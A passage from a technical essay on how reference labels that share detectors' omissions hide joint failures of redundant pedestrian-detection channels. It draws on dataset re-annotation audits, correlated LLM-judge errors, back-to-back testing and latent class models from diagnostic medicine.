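Any positive dependence now makes the channel look better, however rare pedestrians are. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) work through the medical equivalent in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Blood culture, the reference test, never reports typhoid in a healthy patient but finds only half of real cases. They assumed a new test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a group where a fifth of the patients have typhoid. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct, and its apparent specificity is 82%. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among typhoid patients, the apparent sensitivity is 96%, so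 the measured miss rate is 4% instead of the true 20%.

### What this does to the joint failure rate

In the running example, the camera and lidar detectors share a labelling convention that excludes anyone with fewer than ten lidar points. Suppose the acceptance recordings contain 10,000 pedestrians and the convention excludes 100 of them. Both detectors miss the same 90 of these 100 and find the other ten. Among the 9,900 labelled pedestrians, each detector misses 99, including one that both miss.

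| | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector's misses | 99 of 9,900 (1.0%) | 189 of 10,000 (1.9%) |
| Joint misses | 1 of 9,900 (0.01%) | 91 of 10,000 (0.91%) |
| Chance that B misses, given that A does | 1 in 99 (1%) | 91 in 189 (48%) |
| Reduction in misses from adding the second detector | 99-fold | about 2-fold |

The measured miss rate for each detector is too low by a factor of about two, which an ordinary safety margin might cover, but the measured joint miss rate is too low by a factor of 90. The factor is larger for the joint rate because the omitted group adds about 0.9 percentage points to both rates, and the measured joint rate is much smaller.

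In the labelled data, the detectors also appear to fail independently. Two independent detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians should jointly miss about one of the 9,900, which matches the test result. An engineer who checks for common-cause failure by comparing the joint count with the count expected from the product of the individual rates would find no sign of it.

More generally, let u be the share of pedestrians that the convention omits. Then

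true joint miss rate = (1 − u) × (joint miss rate on labelled people) + u × (joint miss rate on omitted people)

With the two joint miss rates fixed at 0.01% and 90%, even very small values of u matter:

| Omitted per 10,000 pedestrians | Each detector's true miss rate | True joint miss rate | True joint rate compared with the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.010% | the same |
| 1 | 1.01% | 0.019% | about 2 times as high |
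| 10 | 1.09% | 0.10% | about 10 times as high |
| 100 | 1.89% | 0.91% | about 90 times as high |

Omitting one pedestrian in 10,000 has almost no effect on the individual failure rates but nearly doubles the joint rate. Reference labels that are accurate enough for testing one channel may therefore be far too inaccurate for testing a pair.

The size of the error also depends on whether both detectors have learned to ignore the omitted people. If the camera detector missed only 5 of the 100, both detectors could miss at most those 5. The true joint failure rate would then be at most 0.06%, which is six times the measured rate but far below 0.91%.

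Random labelling mistakes distort the measured miss rates much less than consistent ones do. If annotators had overlooked 100 people at random, each detector would have missed only about one of them, and the measured rates would have been nearly right.

Labels for people who aren't there have the opposite effect. Suppose that annotators label all 10,000 pedestrians correctly but also draw boxes around 100 reflections, which both detectors rightly ignore. Each detector misses 100 pedestrians, and the pair jointly misses one. The scoring software counts the reflections as 100 more joint misses, which raises the measured joint rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. Teams are likely to notice this mistake because every wrong box appears in the list of joint failures, which someone will look at first, whereas pedestrians omitted from the labels don't appear in that list.

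### The penalty on a channel that is right

Suppose the project considers a third detector, which uses a thermal camera and finds all 100 omitted people. Like the other two, it misses 99 of the labelled pedestrians, one of whom the camera detector also misses. Its true miss rate is 0.99%, about half that of the others. But the scoring software counts all 100 of its detections of omitted people as false alarms. Each of the other two detectors gets only ten such false alarms, for the ten omitted people it finds.

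In the test results, the thermal detector has the same miss rate as the others and ten times as many false alarms from this source. A project that chooses its second channel by test score would therefore reject it and keep the lidar detector. But the camera and thermal detectors together would actually miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, compared with 91 for the camera and lidar detectors.

Tuning has the same effect. If the thermal team raises its detection threshold and its detector no longer detects 90 of the people omitted from the labels and 10 of the labelled ones, it misses 100 more real pedestrians. The test report shows 90 fewer false alarms and only 10 more misses, so the change looks worthwhile. The change also makes the detector's errors more like those of the other two detectors, even though the team knows nothing about them.

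It is less clear how often this happens in practice, although studies have measured several parts of the process. In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), manual checks suggest that about 73% of the detections scored as failures on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, were real objects without labels. Counting them as correct would raise precision, the share of detections that are correct, from 55.5% to about 88%.

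Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the bias from shared errors directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They graded 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using one model's answers in place of the answer key. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Each model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. On four-option questions like these, a judge with independent errors would underrate every model that does better than guessing, so the inflated scores point to shared errors.

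The penalty matters most when one channel shares the reference's errors and its competitor doesn't. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compared two medical tests using an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in their sensitivity or specificity was usually fairly accurate, and was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were uncorrelated with them. The lidar and thermal detectors are in this situation.

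If the channels are similar, shared labels can make comparisons between them more reliable. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of code efficiency, a wrong label is wrong for every model tested. Much of the error therefore cancels when two models are compared, and treating the errors as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the gap between them by two to three times. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, similarly found that better labels changed detectors' scores but left their ranking largely stable. This makes it less likely that wrong labels routinely lead teams to choose the worse detector. However, rankings would also stay stable if all the detectors had learned the same omissions, and a detector that is ranked correctly on its own can still be a poor choice to pair with another.

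Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) describe the same penalty for people who work with an AI assistant in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. If the assistant and the reference both miss a disease, a person who agrees with the assistant is marked right, and a person who spots the disease is marked wrong. They had 51 high-school students classify 50 knee X-rays from a public repository, with and without help from a classifier trained on that repository's labels. Measured against those labels, the classifier's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of radiologists considered only 27 of the images clear enough to classify. On those images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

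The apparent benefit came mostly from the 23 images that the panel found indeterminate, which weakens the experiment's support for the mechanism. The experiment mainly shows that the result depends on how one treats unclear cases. The panel reclassified five of the repository's 25 healthy knees as diseased and none of its 25 diseased knees as healthy, but it also graded more severely overall, which could explain the difference without any systematic error in the repository.

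### Why more data and more review may not help

A confidence interval accounts for the variation that comes from testing a limited sample, but not for errors that would recur in every sample. With one joint miss among 9,900 labelled pedestrians, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, far below the true value of 0.91%. If the project collects a hundred times as much data under the same labelling convention and finds 100 joint misses among 990,000 labelled pedestrians, the interval narrows to between 0.008% and 0.012%, but the estimate stays at about 0.01% and is no closer to the true value.

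The same thing happens even when the errors are independent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that answers half of the questions correctly would get an average score of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Asking more questions brings the score closer to 60%, not 50%. If the judge's two error rates have been measured on answers graded by people, they can be used to calculate the true 50% from the 60%.

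That correction needs judge error rates specific to the model under evaluation, because a judge that shares more errors with one model than with another will accept more of the first model's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using trustworthy labels to measure the error rates separately for each model-judge pair. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested standard correction methods for medical tests on simulated data. All of them performed poorly when the test and the reference had dependent errors, as expected of methods that assume independence.

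Another common remedy is to check only the cases where the channel and the label disagree. Medical statisticians call this *discrepant analysis*, and many of them reject it because it treats every agreement as correct, which tends to overstate a test's accuracy. Subtil and colleagues found, however, that it came closest to the truth in some of their scenarios, particularly when errors were independent.

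When the labels share the detectors' errors, reviewing disagreements can make the measured failure rate slightly less accurate. If the project reviews every disagreement between the labels and the camera and lidar detectors, it will find the ten omitted people whom both detectors reported and add boxes for them. The measured joint miss rate then falls from 1 in 9,900 to 1 in 9,910. The 90 people whom both detectors missed remain unlabelled, because there was no disagreement to review. The same procedure would also remove the wrong boxes around reflections, so it corrects the label errors that raise the measured miss rate but not those that lower it.

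The test counts alone can't reveal the problem either. Comparing one channel with one set of labels sorts the places into four groups: both indicate a pedestrian, only the channel does, only the label does, or neither does. The four shares add up to one, so only three of them are independent. Lu and colleagues point out that there are five unknowns even when errors are independent: how common the condition is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each source. Dependence adds two covariances, which makes seven. Many combinations of values fit the same counts, including some in which the channel is excellent and some in which it repeats the labels' mistakes. Choosing between them takes information from outside the test, such as a second look at the original recordings by someone who doesn't follow the ten-point rule.

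## How wrong are real reference labels, and how far do scores move when they are corrected?

Several teams have rechecked public datasets in this way. In 2021, *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, drew attention to the problem. Later teams have searched the images for objects that nobody had labelled, as well as correcting wrong class names.

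### Labelling four datasets again

Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four widely used datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes recorded from cars, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. They had a budget of 5,000 hours of paid annotation and worked in three stages.

1. Annotators searched each image for one class at a time, such as pedestrians, and put a dot on every instance. Three people did this in turn. Each saw the earlier dots and added any that were missing, and the instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
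2. One annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and a second checked or corrected it.
3. At least 11 people decided which class the object in each box belonged to, or answered "can't solve".

The votes give each object's class a degree of certainty. If 10 of 11 people call an object a pedestrian, that class has a value of about 0.9. The team removed duplicate boxes, adjusted the votes for people's tendency to accept a suggested class, and kept boxes whose leading class had a value above 0.5.

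Some of the differences between the old and new labels are mistakes by the original annotators, and others come from a change of convention. The new annotators had to mark every visible object, which the original makers had not always intended. COCO and KITTI also had no explicit labelling policy that the team could follow, so it wrote its own after studying the existing labels.

### How many objects had no label

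| | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the original labels | 39,597 | 36,781 | 31,561 | 62,649 |
| Boxes in the new labels | 63,348 | 51,487 | 34,262 | 65,856 |
| Change | +60.0% | +40.0% | +8.6% | +5.1% |
| Visible objects without a box, original labels | 41.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects without a box, new labels | 11.6% | 6.1% | 9.3% | 3.8% |
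| Missing boxes, as a share of original boxes | 57.4% | 44.1% | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| The same, counting only clear objects at least 40 pixels tall | 2.4% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The shares of visible objects without a box come from experts who reviewed 500 or 600 images per dataset. For COCO, their figure of 13.1% does not quite fit the other counts. If the new labels add 44% more boxes, the original labels should have missed a larger share of visible objects. COCO often uses one box for a whole crowd or a bowl of fruit, and the reviewers may have counted everything inside such a box as labelled. The 450% rise in labelled carrots in COCO is unlikely to matter to a safety case, but the number of labelled people also rose by 52%, and the number of labelled pedestrians in KITTI rose from 4,487 to 7,381.

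The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on what counts as an error. The stricter count requires a certainty of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels, which reduces KITTI's missing boxes from 22,710 to 961. Penquitt and colleagues describe missing boxes as the main type of label error in all four datasets. Under the stricter count, this is true only of Cityscapes, because the other datasets have more badly placed boxes than missing ones.

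The stricter percentages also somewhat understate how often large objects are missing from the labels, because they divide the number of large missing objects by the number of original boxes of every size. A small object can still be important. In KITTI's images, an adult about 30 metres away is only around 40 pixels tall.

KITTI also has regions marked "don't care", where its makers knew they had left objects unlabelled. About 71% of the missing boxes are in these regions. KITTI's rules don't count these omissions as mistakes, but they exempt the objects from the test, as the ten-point minimum does in the running example. Excluding these regions and applying the stricter count leaves 397 missing boxes, or 1.0% of the original boxes. The earlier worked example omitted the same share of pedestrians, and its true joint miss rate was about 90 times the measured one. Whether the effect is as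 large on KITTI depends on how many of those 397 objects both detectors miss.

Other audits of the same datasets arrived at different totals. *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, by several of the same researchers, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) released a list of 459 label errors in Cityscapes, whereas the later re-annotation found 5,249 missing boxes. A published error count therefore covers the errors that one search found and may not include every error in the dataset.

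The new labels also contain errors. The team reviewed every box that appeared only in the original labels and accepted 70% of them on KITTI and 95% on Pascal VOC as valid objects. The new annotators had overlooked these objects, boxed them differently or found them too uncertain. More than a tenth of KITTI's visible objects had no box even after three searches per class and 11 votes per object.

### How the scores changed

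Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels, using only new labels with a certainty of at least 0.8. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is high if a detector finds most of the labelled objects, reports little else and places its boxes accurately.

| Detector | KITTI | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the dataset's original labels* | | | | |
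| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 → 27.3 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 → 26.7 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.4 → 67.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 → 26.7 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 61.2 → 55.6 |
| *Open-vocabulary* | | | | |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 → 39.4 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 80.0 → 73.8 |
| YOLO-World | 19.9 → 24.4 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 9.3 → 9.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.8 → 49.2 |

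An open-vocabulary detector looks for the objects named in a text prompt. The team did not train these three detectors on the datasets' own labels for this comparison.

On COCO and Pascal VOC every score fell, by up to seven points, mostly because the detectors missed many of the newly labelled small objects. On Cityscapes every score rose. Penquitt and colleagues suggest this happened because some detections that had counted as false alarms now matched a box, and because uncertain objects no longer counted.

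Grounding DINO moved from fourth to second on Cityscapes and from fourth to first on KITTI, but on COCO and Pascal VOC only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places. Correcting labels also had little effect on a comparison outside object detection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents and compared two text-recognition engines, each combined with four classifiers. The corrections changed the better engine's lead by less than half a percentage point with each classifier.

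### Why the trained detectors lost so much on KITTI

The KITTI results are what we would expect if the training and test labels share a convention. RT-DETR-L, YOLOv8-L and Faster R-CNN had learned from KITTI's original labels which objects to report and where to draw the boxes, and the original test labels followed the same rules. Grounding DINO had not learned those rules, so scoring against the original labels penalised it for reporting cars they left out.

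A second experiment supports this explanation. Penquitt and colleagues retrained the three detectors on the new labels and again scored them against both sets. On KITTI, RT-DETR-L gained 34.1 points on the new labels and lost 44.0 on the original ones, and the other two detectors changed in much the same way. Each KITTI detector did well only on the kind of labels it was trained on. On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, where the two sets of labels are more alike, retraining changed no score by more than three points. These results alone do not show which labels are better, and the team notes that judging that independently would require a third set of annotations or another task.

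Several other things could have contributed to the fall, and they do not all point to errors in KITTI.

**Ignored regions.** Most of the added boxes are in regions that developers were supposed to disregard under KITTI's original rules. Detectors trained under those rules scored lower when the added boxes were counted. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the detectors overfitted and do not generalise to the actual task, but counting those boxes also changed the task.

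RT-DETR-L's score on small objects fell from 76.2 to 13.2. Small objects are hard to detect, so some of this fall would probably have occurred whatever labels the detector was trained on. But omitted objects cannot fully explain the fall in its overall score to 27.3. If RT-DETR-L had found the originally labelled objects as well as before and none of the added ones, that score would have fallen only to roughly 49. Its score on large objects, very few of which lacked a box, also fell from 80.2 to 44.4.

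After relabelling, RT-DETR-L's score fell from 96.2 to 50.2 under a lenient requirement for how far a detection must overlap the reference box, and from 87.8 to 26.8 under a stricter one. Grounding DINO gained 6 points under the lenient requirement and 15 under the strict one. The new annotators seem to have placed box edges differently, in a way that suits Grounding DINO better. Edge placement is also part of a labelling convention, though a few pixels may not matter when a car only needs to decide whether to brake.

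KITTI's makers withhold their test labels, so the team split the labelled images into 80% for training and 20% for validation. It is unclear which of these images the published scores cover. If they include training images, the high original scores partly reflect memorised labels. Even the validation images may not be fully independent of the training images. The earlier pedestrian audit made its 80/20 split at random, and if this one was too, nearly identical scenes could appear in both sets, because KITTI's images come from recorded drives.

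The 51-point fall therefore shows how closely a detector can adapt to one set of labelling rules, and how little a high score under those rules guarantees under another. It does not measure how many of KITTI's labels are wrong. Grounding DINO's gain is clearer evidence that the original labels penalised correct detections, because the team had not trained the model on any of the images, so the choice of images cannot explain the gain.

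### Other driving and medical data

Labels can also be wrong about where an object is. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car at motorway speed moves three metres. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes that fitted the laser points but not the object's position at the time the box was supposed to represent. For ten sequences from each of three datasets, the team calculated a physically possible path for each moving object and shifted the boxes onto it. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. Errors grew with speed and were no smaller for nearby objects. In one dataset, Argoverse 2, the team chose the sequences with the fastest traffic, so typical errors there are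 probably smaller.

These errors tended to place boxes ahead of the vehicle in Argoverse 2 and behind it in the other two datasets. A camera detector and a lidar detector trained on such boxes might both learn to report a lorry a metre from its true position, and a test using boxes with the same error would count both as accurate.

Justo Miro and colleagues treated Argoverse 2's validation boxes as correct and added random errors of about the size they had measured, rather than rescoring detectors on corrected labels. The VoxelNeXt detector's average precision fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is nearly twice its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. But random errors are a poor substitute for systematic ones, because a detector can learn only a systematic shift. The experiment shows that scores are sensitive to errors of this size. It does not show that the two detectors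 were ranked wrongly, because the previous best detector would presumably have lost points too.

Correcting only the training data can make a model score lower than it should. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) compared models that assign a class to every laser point in the nuScenes dataset. The study removed wrongly annotated points from the training data but kept them in the validation data, where they make up at least 5.69% of the points. It gave this as a reason all the models scored a little low. The comparison between the models was still fair because they all had the same training data.

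A small medical audit also examined cases where the model and the label agreed, which most audits skip. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists rescored 84 images without knowing the original labels: all 11 false positives, all 33 false negatives, and 40 images on which the model and the label agreed.

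| Model and original label | Images | Panel disagreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive, label negative | 11 | 6 |
| Model negative, label positive | 33 | 3 |
| Both positive | 20 | 0 |
| Both negative | 20 | 5 |

The researchers used the last two groups to check that the panel's standards matched the original annotators'. The panel disagreed with a quarter of the 20 shared negatives, though with so few images the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. If the panel was right, the model and the original annotators had missed the same parasites, which is the kind of error that discrepant analysis overlooks. The panel may instead have been more willing to call an image positive, which would also weaken the case for the six corrections in the model's favour.

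### Answer keys for language models

Language models are often scored against a fixed answer key, so a wrong key affects every model in the same way. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The question or reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 19. Every model's score rose after correction, although part of the rise came from dropping faulty questions. Language models can also introduce errors into the key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a reference answer for which GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Audits of this kind usually start from answers marked wrong, so they tend to find key errors that lower scores. *Jais 3* (2026), which audited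 Arabic benchmarks, reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had failed, and its developers acknowledge that they could not detect defects in questions that every selected model "answered correctly". A wrong key can also raise the score of a model that agrees with it. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the benchmark or having been tuned too closely to it.

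### Nobody has counted joint failures before and after correction

All these audits report scores for one model at a time. No published study appears to have compared how often two redundant channels fail together before and after the labels are corrected. That comparison would directly test the central claim about shared labels.

Two studies come fairly close. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows that images many vision models get wrong are unusually likely to be mislabeled, and that the effect grows as the selection becomes stricter. This finding does not cover failures that the test missed. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) includes checks on both corrected labels and errors shared between models. Corrected labels ruled out the original answer for 49 of 473 ImageNet images. However, the models were image classifiers, not channels of a safety system.

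The recall figures that Penquitt and colleagues published for KITTI allow a rough calculation of how often two detectors miss the same object. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here measured against the labels and averaged over classes and several overlap requirements. The share of objects that both detectors miss is at most the lower of their two miss rates, and at least the sum of those rates minus 100%, or zero if that is negative.

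| Labels | RT-DETR-L misses | YOLOv8-L misses | Both miss, at least | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 20.8% | 0% | 14.5% |
| New | 58.8% | 64.0% | 22.8% | 58.8% |

The two ranges do not overlap, so the measured joint miss rate must have risen by at least eight percentage points when the new labels replaced the old ones. On the other three datasets, the ranges for the same two detectors overlap, so the joint rate could have risen or fallen.

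This still falls well short of the missing study. Both detectors use camera images and were trained on the same labels, so nobody would choose them as a diverse pair. A "miss" here includes a detection whose box is slightly out of place, and many of the added objects are in regions that KITTI marked for developers to ignore. A proper count would match both detectors' outputs to each object under both sets of labels, and give separate results for objects that are large, clear and close enough to matter.

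## Can comparing the channels with each other reveal what shared labels hide?

Relabelling takes a lot of work. Penquitt and colleagues collected class votes from at least 11 people for each object. With redundant channels, a project can do a check that takes less work by running them on the same recordings and comparing their outputs directly, before anyone has labelled the recordings. Labels then don't affect the scoring, although they may have shaped both channels during training.

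### Testing the channels back to back

In back-to-back testing, engineers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate every case where the outputs differ. Popov and Littlewood point out that this needs no oracle, meaning a judge that knows the correct output for each test case. The comparison reveals a failure if only one version fails, but if both fail, it reveals the failure only if they fail in different ways.

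Popov and Littlewood could not model the general case, in which some coincident failures match and others don't, so they worked out the two extremes. In one, coincident failures never match, so every failure produces a mismatch and the comparison works as well as a perfect oracle. Even then, testing both versions on the same suite creates extra dependence between them.

If two versions that fail on the same demand always give the same wrong output, comparing them exposes only the demands on which one fails and the other succeeds. Fixing the faults behind those failures makes each version more reliable but doesn't improve the system, which already handled those demands. After exhaustive testing, both versions fail on exactly the same demands, so the pair is no more reliable than either version alone.

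Where a real pair falls between these extremes depends largely on how many different wrong outputs are possible. Two programs that calculate a distance can both be wrong and still give different numbers. But two detectors that miss the same pedestrian both report nothing, so comparing them does not reveal the miss. The pessimistic extreme is therefore the realistic one for missed pedestrians.

In the running example, the camera and lidar detectors each miss 189 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 91 of these are the same people. Back-to-back testing would produce 196 mismatches, 98 from each detector's separate misses. Suppose the teams repair all of them perfectly:

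| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector's misses | 189 (1.89%) | 91 (0.91%) |
| Joint misses | 91 (0.91%) | 91 (0.91%) |
| Chance that B misses, given that A does | 48% | 100% |

Comparing the camera detector with the thermal one would be far more useful. Of the 287 people that at least one detector misses, both miss only one, so the comparison would reveal the other 286. These include the 90 people who are missing from the labels and whom the camera detector also misses.

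A mismatch shows that at least one detector is wrong, but not which one. If the reviewer decides by checking the reference labels or reapplying the ten-point rule, those 90 people will be counted as false alarms by the thermal detector. The reviewer has to look at the recording and judge whether a person is there.

### Searching for wrong labels with a detector

Label-error detectors compare a model's output with the labels instead of with another channel. If the model predicts a pedestrian where the labels have none, the detector can flag that location for human review. It can also flag labeled boxes that seem misplaced or misclassified.

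Developers have often evaluated these tools on artificial errors. Penquitt and colleagues used a large collection of real errors from the re-annotation of KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC. They compared three published methods (loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect) with a much simpler procedure, which ranks all reports without a matching label by the detector's confidence. Grounding DINO supplied the reports for every method except loss inspection, which needed a different detector. A proposal counted as correct even if it overlapped the error only slightly, because a human reviewer needs only a rough hint.

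In the table, precision is the share of proposals that point to a real error, and recall is the share of real errors found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranking by confidence* | | | | |
| Precision | 28% | 38% | 37% | 57% |
| Recall | 44% | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| F1 | 34% | 44% | 44% | 59% |
| *Best of the three published methods* | | | | |
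| F1 | 30% | 31% | 36% | 37% |
| *Reviewing every unmatched report* | | | | |
| Precision | 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

Simple ranking beat all three published methods on every dataset, but it still missed more than a third of the errors on KITTI and more than half on Cityscapes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 score, and a project with unchecked labels would not know that threshold.

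Reviewing every unmatched report found nearly all the errors, but a reviewer would have to examine about 50 to 250 reports for each real error, which Penquitt and colleagues call impractical. Precision that low suggests that Grounding DINO's raw output contains so many very low-scoring reports that almost any missing object has one nearby. In practice, reviewers will find a missing object only if the detector scores it higher than most of the false ones.

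Grounding DINO had not been trained on these datasets' labels, but the camera detector in the running example was trained on labels that treat people between parked vans as background. It would probably give such a person about the same score as a shadow, or report nothing. If it reports nothing, changing the threshold will not help, because the proposals come only from the detector's reports. Adding detectors helps only if at least one of them responds to the person.

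This may also explain why methods that do well on artificial errors struggle with real ones. If a researcher deletes boxes at random, many of the deleted objects are clearly visible, and the detector has been trained on many similar labelled objects. Annotators more often leave out small, hidden or crowded objects, which are also difficult for detectors. If a labelling rule excludes a whole group of objects, the detector is never trained on a labelled example from that group.

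### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Medical statisticians have tried to estimate the accuracy of several tests just from how often they agree. Their *latent class models* treat the true state, such as whether a patient is ill, as hidden. Fitting a model means finding the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that best reproduce how often each combination of test results occurs.

K channels that each answer yes or no can produce 2ᴷ combinations of answers, which give 2ᴷ − 1 independent frequencies. If the channels err independently at places with the same true state, there are 2K + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each channel, and the share of places that contain a pedestrian. Each pair of channels that may err together adds two unknown covariances, one for each true state.

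| Channels | Observed frequencies | Unknowns with independent errors | Unknowns if any pair may err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Two channels can't give a unique answer, for the same reason that one channel and one set of labels can't. Three channels supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns if their errors are independent, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. Adding one dependence term raises the number of unknowns to eight. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, which examines tests for the bacterium *Campylobacter*, therefore requires at least four tests for its models with a dependence term.

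Two channels can be enough if a project tests them in two places where pedestrians are not equally common. A busy street and a quiet one supply three frequencies each, giving six frequencies to estimate six unknowns (two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities). Hui and Walter introduced this method for medical tests. It requires each channel to be equally accurate on both streets, which is doubtful if the busy street has more parked vans. Like the basic model with three channels, it also requires independent errors.

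*Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification*, which applies the method to genetics, calls independence an "uncheckable but usually justifiable" assumption. This assumption is much harder to justify for channels that were trained on labels with the same omissions.

### A good fit with the wrong answer

Suppose the project runs the camera, lidar and thermal detectors at 100,000 places, of which 10,000 contain a pedestrian and 90,000 are empty. No detector raises a false alarm. The camera and lidar detectors miss the same 90 of the people whom the labelling convention omits, and the thermal detector finds all 90. Each detector also misses 99 other pedestrians, with hardly any overlap between the detectors.

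An analyst who doesn't know any of this fits a latent class model that assumes independent errors:

| Detectors that report a pedestrian | Actual count | Count under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9,615 | 9,616 |
| Camera and lidar | 98 | 97 |
| Camera and thermal | 98 | 97 |
| Lidar and thermal | 97 | 97 |
| Thermal only | 91 | 91 |
| Lidar only | 1 | 1 |
| Camera only | 0 | 1 |
| None | 90,000 | 90,000 |

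The model fits the data almost perfectly, but it counts 90 real pedestrians as false alarms by the thermal detector. In the fitted model there are 9,910 pedestrians, and each detector finds 99% of them. Two independent detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss only about one, so a model that assumes independence has to treat the 90 places where only the thermal detector responds as false alarms. It estimates that the camera and lidar detectors both miss about one pedestrian, when they actually both miss 91.

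A model that allows these two detectors to err together could reproduce the same counts with no false alarms. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right, but someone could quickly find out by looking at the 90 recordings.

Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe the same danger in veterinary medicine. If two inaccurate tests often make the same errors and a third, accurate test does not, a model that assumes independence may overrate the first two and underrate the third. To correct this, they start from a guess about the accuracies and dependences, then re-estimate each in turn while holding the other fixed. This works around the shortage of frequencies, but the result depends on reasonable starting values.

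Checks of the model's fit are not a reliable warning either. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million datasets with four tests, where tests 1 and 2 shared errors among ill patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three common checks. The checks detected a poor overall fit in 65% to 74% of cases, but identified tests 1 and 2 as the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% and wrongly identified tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests, with a median error of about nine percentage points.

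Such models can still work better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) simulated five tests, one of which found only 65% of real cases. Analyses that treated this test as the truth underestimated the specificity of the other four by 10% to 20%. Latent class models gave nearly unbiased estimates of sensitivity even when they assumed the wrong kind of dependence, although their uncertainty ranges were then often too narrow. The paper recommends allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, because doing so loses little precision. This advice works for five tests, but two or three channels in a car may not supply enough frequencies to follow it.

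More recent work has not removed the need to know which tests depend on each other. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) got much better estimates than an independence model gave when they specified the correct dependent pairs. When the software had to identify the pairs, it did reasonably well if the dependence was confined to ill or to healthy patients, but often failed to reach an answer in more complicated cases.

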